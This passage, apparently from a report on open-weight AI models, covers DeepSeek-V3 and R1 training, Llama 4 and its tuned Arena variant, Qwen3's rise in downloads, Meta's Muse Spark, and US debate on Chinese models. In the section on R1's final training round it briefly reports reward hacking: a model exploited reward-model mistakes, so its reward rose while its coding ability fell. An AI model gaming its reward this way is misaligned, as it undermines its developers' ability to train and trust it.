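| HumanEval | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual questions) | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |

DeepSeek's test conditions seem to have put Llama at a disadvantage. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists higher scores for the same Llama model, including 61.6 on MMLU-Pro and 53.8 on MATH. DeepSeek-V3 still beats those scores, but by a smaller margin.

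The most important reason is probably the mixture-of-experts design. Computation depends only on the active parameters, but a model can store what it has learned in all its parameters, and V3 has 671 billion in total, compared with Llama's 405 billion. Alibaba's experience supports this explanation. It found that its closed mixture-of-experts model, Qwen2.5-Turbo, performed about as well as the dense 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but was much cheaper to train.

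The training data probably mattered as well. V3 leads by the most in mathematics, programming and exam questions, and does not lead in reading comprehension or in predicting ordinary text, as you would expect from a model trained on more technical material. DeepSeek says it raised the share of mathematics and code compared with V2, but gives no percentages. Meta's mix was already 25% mathematics and reasoning and 17% code, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

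DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens rather than only the next one, which gave it more to learn from in each passage. In a test on a smaller model, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and raised most other scores slightly.

Some of V3's ability may have come from accidental distillation of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by those models, but said it had not added them on purpose. DeepSeek published no experiment that separates all these causes at full scale, so their relative importance is uncertain.

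### The lead changes hands in December 2024

Lambert and Brand tracked the highest-rated open-weight model from each region on Arena. The best Chinese model passed the best American one in December 2024, with the release of DeepSeek-V3, and the Chinese lead grew through January 2026. Chinese models also took the lead in late 2024 on a benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The date is fairly secure, since Arena votes and benchmark scores both support it and the lead lasted over a year.

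DeepSeek-V3 became the best available open-weight model before most users had moved from Llama. For release restraint, this change in capability mattered more than the later change in usage. Until then, it had seemed that open-weight models would stay near the closed frontier only if Meta kept paying for them. DeepSeek had now published a better model using 2,048 chips of a restricted type, so Meta could no longer have held open-weight models back by stopping.

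### R1-Zero: learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could solve much harder problems if it first wrote a long chain of reasoning. But OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes. DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model in January 2025 and explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

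The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by giving the V3 base model problems whose answers a program could check, with no worked solutions to imitate. The program compared final answers to mathematics problems with the correct ones and ran code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to answers that kept the reasoning in a marked section, separate from the final result. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check automatically.

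For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer's reward, r_i, with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how much the model can change at once. A problem the model always solves or never solves has no effect, because all 16 rewards are the same. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how well an answer is going, but the group comparison makes that unnecessary.

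DeepSeek measured the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. A single answer from the model was correct 15.6% of the time at the start of training and 77.9% of the time by the end. When the trained model answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%.

The answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. The model rechecked its work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as behaviour that emerged without instruction, and the rewards did not target it. But the use of "wait" rose sharply only after about step 8,000, and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may account for some of the change.

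The starting model mattered too. The V3 base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning as selecting good solutions from those the base model could already produce. When DeepSeek trained the smaller Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, it scored only 47.0% on the same competition.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor assistant because its answers mixed English and Chinese, were hard to read and often failed to follow instructions. DeepSeek made R1 from the V3 base model in four stages.

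DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, which R1-Zero had generated and people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural style. It then applied reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests.

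General requests have no answer that a program can check, so in the last round DeepSeek used reward models, which are trained to score whether an answer is helpful or safe. The model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used reward models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that this kind of reward is workable only once the model's reasoning is solid.

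Scores after each stage show what was lost and regained:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

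The extra stages did little for mathematics and mainly turned a specialised problem-solver into a usable product. All the training that DeepSeek lists on top of V3, including R1-Zero, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rental rate. That again excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model.

### R1 against Llama and o1

DeepSeek's published results, in per cent, put R1 far above Llama and close to o1:

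| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 24.5 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
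| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 5.8 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.1 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China. R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and software repair, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and well behind in factual knowledge.

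R1's training data could have included discussions of the 2024 competition. DeepSeek removed text that matched its test questions word for word, but it admits that this can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 competition is a better check because it was held after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it, compared with 80% for o1, so R1's ability was real.

The comparison with Llama is uneven because R1 generates far more tokens per question. On a set of 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, which like Llama answers without a long chain of reasoning, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving the older type of model more attempts didn't help much. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%.

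On 24 January 2025, R1 also shared first place with o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini in Arena's ranking by user votes, adjusted for the style of answers. An open-weight model was now level with the best closed ones in that ranking, though only for general conversation.

### The MIT licence and the distilled models

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The licence has no company-size threshold and no naming rule. Developers were free to train other models on R1's outputs and could see its full chain of reasoning.

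DeepSeek did this itself and published six smaller models. It fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training, without any further reinforcement learning:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
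| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as a Llama model more than twice its size. DeepSeek emphasized that the smallest of these models beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics. Neither of those closed models was a reasoning model, however, and both scored far higher than the small model in science and on LiveCodeBench. The small model did have a higher rating than either on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

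Distillation also worked better than repeating R1's training on a small scale. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME when trained to imitate R1, compared with 47.0% through its own reinforcement learning. A developer with modest hardware could therefore use ordinary fine-tuning to get most of R1's mathematical ability into a much smaller model, without the computing power or expertise needed to build R1.

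## Llama 4, Qwen3 and the movement of users in 2025

Llama had lost the lead in capability by January 2025, but it was still the most downloaded open-weight family. Mark Zuckerberg expected Llama 4 to regain the lead. He told investors that month that Meta had built Llama 3 to make open models competitive with closed ones, but "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the end of the summer, Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads, and no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter.

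### What Meta released in April

Meta published Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, Saturday. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes the company's first mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 16 | Not released |

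Maverick alternates ordinary layers with expert layers, which send each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256. Meta trained the models on text, images and video together, so they can answer questions about pictures. Scout accepts up to 10 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for Llama 3.1.

Meta used Behemoth, which was still in training, as a teacher model for Maverick. Maverick learned partly from the actual next token in its training text and partly from the probabilities Behemoth gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the actual token alone.

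Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) reports that Maverick was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's total and 6% of Llama 3.1 405B's, excluding the compute used for the teacher model. Meta had clearly adopted the less compute-intensive way of building large models. It claimed that Maverick matched the latest DeepSeek-V3 in reasoning and coding with less than half the active parameters. Meta did not yet have a reasoning model to compete with DeepSeek-R1, but heise online's *Llama 4* reported that a fourth model, Llama 4 Reasoning, was due soon.

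### The version on the leaderboard

Meta's announcement also gave Maverick a rating of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version", which nobody could download.

Users soon noticed that the two versions behaved differently. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Arena changed its policies and added the released Maverick. That version ranked 32nd on 11 April, below several older models including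 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* noted that Meta had not broken the rules in force at the time.

Meta also had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, or 43 including the image leaderboard, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper's researchers tested how much a developer could gain by choosing among versions. They submitted two versions of one of their own models, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, though each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points.

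Arena replied that any developer could test variants if capacity allowed, and that the study's larger estimate of about 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen themselves. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. A model with an 11-point advantage would win about 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model. If Arena is right, lucky votes explain very little of the gap between second place and 32nd, and tuning for voters' tastes explains most of it. Zuckerberg more or less agreed, saying on a podcast quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning.

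A separate rumour accused Meta of cheating on its other benchmarks. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called it "simply not true". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The Arena episode fits that description. The evidence for other tests is mainly LeCun's word, which he gave as he was leaving the company.

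### A decent model and a failed one

The downloadable version of Maverick was better than the leaderboard affair suggested. Interconnects found it "quite smart" on ordinary hosting services and blamed much of the damage on the leaderboard version's juvenile style. Artificial Analysis rated the new models among the best that answer without long reasoning, but results on other outside tests ranged from middling to bad, perhaps partly because hosting companies had trouble setting up the models.

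Scout's huge context window was less useful than it looked. Meta had published few long-input results beyond a test in which the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. A model can pass that test and still be unable to reason about a long document, and Llama 4 struggled with harder long-context tasks.

Meta never released Behemoth. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Meta postponed the model to June and then to "fall or later" because engineers could not improve it enough. Meta had not publicly promised a release date. An early version of Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests but trailed DeepSeek-R1, which had a third as many parameters and had been free to download since January.

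In July, the industry analysts Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) set out in *Meta Superintelligence* what they believed had gone wrong. Meta has not confirmed their account, but it is specific.

One suspected fault was in the attention step, where a model normally compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. To reduce this work, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks and, in most layers, compared each token only with earlier ones in its own block. In those layers, the first token of a block isn't compared with anything before it. A long chain of reasoning runs over several blocks, so the model can lose track of its earlier steps. The analysts believe Meta lacked the long-context tests that would have revealed this.

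Another was in the routing. DeepSeek-V3's router picks experts for each token. Behemoth's initially picked tokens for each expert, with each expert taking

N = K × T / E

tokens, where T is the number of tokens in a batch, E the number of experts and K the average number of experts per token. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, every expert gets exactly 8,000 tokens, so none sits idle. But several experts may pick the same token while others get little attention. The method also suits text generation badly, because a model writes one token at a time and the experts have hardly anything to choose from. Meta changed to the usual method partway through training and, in the analysts' judgement, ended up with a worse model than if it had used that method from the start.

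Meta also switched partway through the training run from public web collections to pages gathered by its own crawler, and struggled to clean them and remove duplicates. Competing research groups had added design changes to the model without testing each one properly, and nobody in charge decided which direction to take.

### Qwen3

Alibaba released Qwen3 later the same month. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 and 235 billion. All eight are under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba doubled the training text to 36 trillion tokens, partly by using an earlier Qwen model to extract text from PDF documents, and raised the number of languages from 29 to 119.

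Each Qwen3 model can either answer at once or reason at length first, and users can limit how many tokens it spends on reasoning. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 81.5% of the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Alibaba's report lists 70.0% for DeepSeek-R1, below the 75% in DeepSeek's own paper, but Qwen3 is ahead by either figure. Alibaba trained the smaller models largely on the outputs of the bigger ones. Like DeepSeek, it had found that this worked better for small models than reinforcement learning and took less computing power.

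Alibaba compared the base models, before any chat training:

| Test | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.9 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.9 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| MATH | 63.3 | 62.6 | 71.8 |
| EvalPlus (short programming problems) | 68.4 | 63.8 | 77.6 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 83.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in many languages) | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.5 |

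Qwen3 beat both Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 on every test but INCLUDE, 14 of 15 in all. Maverick beat DeepSeek-V3 on seven. Alibaba's figures may understate V3's performance, since DeepSeek had reported a higher MMLU-Pro score of 64.4. Even so, Meta had roughly caught up with DeepSeek's model from the previous December, and Alibaba passed both within weeks. Some of Qwen3's advantage may come from the greater computation used to train it. By the same rule as before, its training took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, more than twice Maverick's total.

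The difference at smaller sizes affected far more people. Scout, the smallest Llama 4, needs about 55 gigabytes even with its weights compressed to four bits each. That fits on one H100, a data-centre chip, as Meta advertised, but no consumer graphics card could hold it. Qwen3-32B needs about 16 gigabytes with the same compression, and its base model beat Scout's by 65.5 to 56.1 on MMLU-Pro and by 61.6 to 51.7 on MATH. Scout is faster, though, because it uses about half as many parameters for each token.

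### The summer releases

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Z.ai released GLM-4.5, another large mixture-of-experts model, the same month. Developers who wanted a top-end alternative to DeepSeek now had several, all of them Chinese.

OpenAI then released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August, while Meta was losing the open-weight market. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before releasing them, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm.

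### Counting the users

*The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, is the fullest record of where users went. It covers about 1,500 language models and excludes image generators and other specialised models that can dominate the download tables. Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly download figures for six leading organisations from November 2023 to 10 July 2025, and they filtered out unusual spikes. Since then, their own program has recorded download totals for all the models every day, without filtering. OpenRouter supplied a list of the ten most-used open models for each month.

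Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. The totals, in millions, then grew quickly:

| Developers based in | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 |
| United States | 177 | 723 |
| Europe | 65 | 163 |

China's lead in downloads depends on Alibaba's Qwen models, which account for most of the Chinese total. By March 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times. All the other Chinese developers together had about 210 million downloads, less than a third of the American total.

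Qwen passed Llama in downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. Half a year later, Llama had 476 million and Qwen had almost twice as many. Qwen's share of new derivatives reached 69% in February 2026, while Llama's had fallen to 11% from its peak of 44%.

The change on OpenRouter was quicker. Among the open models in its data, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though zero means only that no Llama model made the monthly top ten. DeepSeek took most of what Meta lost and had 75.6% in June. Its share then fell to 31.1% by January 2026 as users tried newer models. One of them, MiMo-V2-Flash from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, came out in December and had 27.2% in January.

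Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source for their own study. They thought its users and selection of models were too limited, and its figures were skewed towards models that people can't easily get from another online service. Because Llama was available almost everywhere, this skew might exaggerate the speed of Meta's fall on OpenRouter, but it seems unlikely to have caused the fall by itself.

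### Why the dates differ

A reader can find several dates for the moment when Qwen overtook Llama, mostly because people count different things.

Lambert and Brand's "September 2025" is a little misleading because they label each month by its first day, so the September figure covers downloads to the end of August. Qwen led by 1.7 million at that point, about half of one per cent, and they had stopped filtering out spikes only weeks earlier. Their count starts in November 2023, so it misses Llama 2's first months. Any of these could move the date Qwen took the lead by a month or more, but none could account for its later lead of 466 million.

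A running total also lags behind current use. Llama had a large stock of old downloads, so Qwen could only catch up by getting more new ones than Llama each month. Qwen must therefore have become the more popular choice some time before its total passed Llama's.

Counting new derivatives puts Qwen in the lead much earlier. Lambert and Brand date the change to June 2024, but they attribute that month's figure mostly to spam, and Llama had its best month in August 2024. Spring 2025 is a safer estimate, because Qwen's share of new derivatives stayed at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards.

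Longpre and colleagues studied downloads of 851,000 models of every type, using Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day. For recent trends they counted only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading obsolete ones. For example, a popular program for running language models downloads OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model from 2022, whenever its developers test the program.

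In one count of downloads for the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%, both well ahead of Meta, which was not among the top ten developers. The count's age limit on models greatly reduced Meta's share, since it excluded Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Qwen's share was probably reduced too, because the count credits a repackaged model to whoever repackaged it. One such group, the LM Studio community, had 16.4% of downloads, more than any developer of original models.

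The agreement between the two studies matters more than the date either one gives. Lambert gathered his first figures to argue for more investment in American open models, so he had a reason to notice American decline. Longpre's team used cleaner records and a different method, and also found that China had passed the United States by the summer of 2025.

### Two successors to one family

Llama 3.1 offered both a very large model and small ones that people could run at home. No single model family replaced it in both roles. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track for models with at least 250 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% for models with fewer than 10 billion.

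Qwen's small models are very widely used. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Automated testing surely inflates that figure, but the derivatives also suggest wide use, and making a derivative takes some work.

For most of 2025, someone looking for the most capable open weights would have gone to DeepSeek or one of its closest rivals. But the typical adapted model on Hugging Face was increasingly built on Qwen, and it inherited Alibaba's refusal training or the lack of it. A safety measure aimed at only one of these companies would therefore miss many open-weight models.

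### What Llama kept, and what other Americans gained

Llama lost share in a fast-growing market, but it didn't lose all its users. Nearly a third of its 476 million downloads came after Qwen overtook it. In May 2026 the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1 was still the most downloaded model of its size, ahead of Qwen2.5's 134 million downloads. People who have built a working product around a model have little reason to replace it, and researchers often keep using an old model so that they can compare results.

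Neither Llama 4 Scout nor Llama 4 Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models of its size in the same figures, although both size classes have few competitors.

Other American releases did unusually well. On Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model with the tenth-ranked one of similar size and age, gpt-oss-120b scored 19 a week after release and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, scored 17 after a week in early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 stayed below 1. The size class somewhat inflates gpt-oss's score, because few popular models had between 100 and 250 billion parameters. But OpenAI's handful of models were downloaded 79 million times between July 2025 and the following spring, compared with 118 million for DeepSeek's models.

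These successes were still small next to Qwen's. Nvidia, IBM, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and a few smaller American newcomers together had about 56 million downloads from August 2025 to March 2026, while Qwen had 154 million in February alone.

### Why Meta lost its lead

Users were already leaving Llama when Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so neither that model nor the Arena affair can have started the decline. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, DeepSeek-V3 took the lead in capability that December, and Meta's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked in January 2025, the month R1 came out. A very good Llama 4 might have brought users back, but the one Meta released gave them no strong reason to return, and the Arena affair lost Meta some of the goodwill that might have persuaded them to wait for the next model.

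Llama's weaker capability is probably the main reason users left it on hosting services. Someone who rents a model by the token doesn't need to own the hardware and can switch in minutes. DeepSeek offered a better general model from December and a reasoning model from January, while Meta offered no reasoning model.

Downloads and derivatives have more to do with the range of model sizes. Lambert argued in Interconnects in April that the standard open model family needn't include the best model overall, but must come in many sizes that run on ordinary hardware. Qwen2.5 already did, while Meta chose to compete with DeepSeek. Models below 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of tracked downloads, so a Llama generation that started at 109 billion could not compete for most of them, however well it performed. Lambert also wrote the later download study, but he made this argument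 before he had the figures that support it.

Meta had also slowed down. Llama 2 came less than five months after the first LLaMA, Llama 3 nine months after Llama 2, and Llama 4 almost twelve months after Llama 3.

The licence is a weaker explanation. Meta still required derivatives to carry the Llama name, and its usage policy barred people in the European Union from using Llama 4's image abilities, while DeepSeek and Qwen imposed almost no conditions. But Llama 3.1 had the same naming rule when Llama's share of derivatives was at its highest. Developers seem to have accepted the terms while Llama was clearly the best choice, then counted them as one more reason to leave when it no longer was.

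Meta lost users because it had stopped making the models they wanted. Users do not seem to have turned against American models in general, since they took up the gpt-oss models.

The reason a company with so much money did so is harder to establish. LeCun blamed pressure from Zuckerberg to develop AI too quickly, according to Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced*. Patel and colleagues emphasized poor coordination and bad data. The two accounts are compatible, since a team in a hurry is more likely to skip the small experiments that would have exposed Behemoth's faults. LeCun said Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole group. Within months Zuckerberg was hiring a new group, and some Meta executives were discussing whether to drop Behemoth and build a closed model instead, according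 to a report quoted by Siegler.

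## Meta's closed models and its return to open weights in 2026

Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and published no large open-weight model until October. By then Moonshot AI and Z.ai led in open-weight models, Qwen had a larger lead in use than Llama ever had, and officials in Washington had spent the summer arguing about whether Americans should be able to use Chinese weights at all.

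### Muse Spark

Muse Spark came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group Zuckerberg hired in 2025 and put under Alexandr Wang. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company spent nine months rebuilding its methods for the first and largest stage of training. To measure the gain, Meta trained a series of small models, extrapolated from them, and concluded that it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Training Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, so Meta was claiming that roughly 2 × 10^23 would now be enough.

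The new model reasons before it answers, which no released Llama 4 model did. Its Contemplating mode runs several copies on a problem in parallel, and Meta reported that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Meta admitted that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks that an AI agent does on its own.

People could use Muse Spark on Meta's website and in its app, and Meta gave selected developers a private preview of its API. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the release a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and noted that Meta's shares rose 6% that day. But Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

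In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't sell access to them. That was changing in 2026, as Meta followed the preview with a general API and released Muse Spark 1.1 in July. Zuckerberg advertised the model as strong and very cheap, although Fortune (2026) reported that it ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on one coding leaderboard.

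### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2 had a year earlier, and Moonshot priced it far below comparable closed models. Moonshot offered it first as a service and promised to release the weights on 27 July.

In early rankings collected by Lawfare, Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second on an index from the testing company Vals AI and first on an Arena ranking for website code. These rankings included closed models, so Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model of that month. Moonshot said the model still trailed the most powerful closed models.

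Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it and Kimi K3 together at the top of the open-weight models, with no firm order between them. Their strengths may differ. In July, the British and American government testing institutes jointly found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse than other frontier models at cyberattacks. The American standards agency NIST later identified Z.ai's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet in that field, according to a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

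### How far ahead Qwen is

On 15 August, Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba said its open-weight models had received more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted about 2 billion downloads for Alibaba in 2026, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

Alibaba's number works out to 500 million downloads a month, which is hard to reconcile with the 154 million that Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Part of the difference is that they track a selection of language models, while Alibaba has published more than 460 models of many kinds. Alibaba may also have counted downloads from other sites, such as its own ModelScope. Hugging Face uses the same method for Alibaba, Meta and Google, so its figure is better for comparing them. By that measure, Alibaba had almost nine times Meta's downloads.

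There is a similar gap between counts of Qwen derivatives. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448, up from about 113,000 in Hugging Face's March report. Alibaba's total probably includes models that merely mention Qwen in their tags. By Hugging Face's stricter count, Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. That rate was steady through the first seven months of the year and didn't depend on new releases.

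Qwen's advantage had been much smaller in 2025. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted over 750 million downloads that year for the small Qwen2.5 models and over 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. They stopped counting each model a year after its release, which excluded Llama 3.1 downloads after July, so the real gap was even narrower.

Most of this activity has little to do with the most capable open models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises the same August report, attributes 83% of all downloads in the site's history to models with fewer than a billion parameters. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Meta's 227 million downloads must therefore have come largely from old Llama models, and Kimi K3 could have changed what attackers and businesses were able to do without ranking near the top of the table.

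### What Washington considered

American officials had discussed restricting Chinese weights well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed people close to the administration, describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.
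- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about the developers, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order under which an American company could host a Chinese model only if it guaranteed the model's security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

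Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four. The Entity List proposal returned in 2026, when a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Kimi K3 revived the other ideas a month later. By then, some of the officials who had blocked them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left. American companies were also turning to a Chinese model that cost less than closed models and was nearly as good. One of Axios's sources expected a slower approach than a ban, through procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

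David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, those developers or their allies proposed a ban on open models. The developers would gain from a ban, but the claim that they repeatedly proposed one comes from a single anonymous source. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

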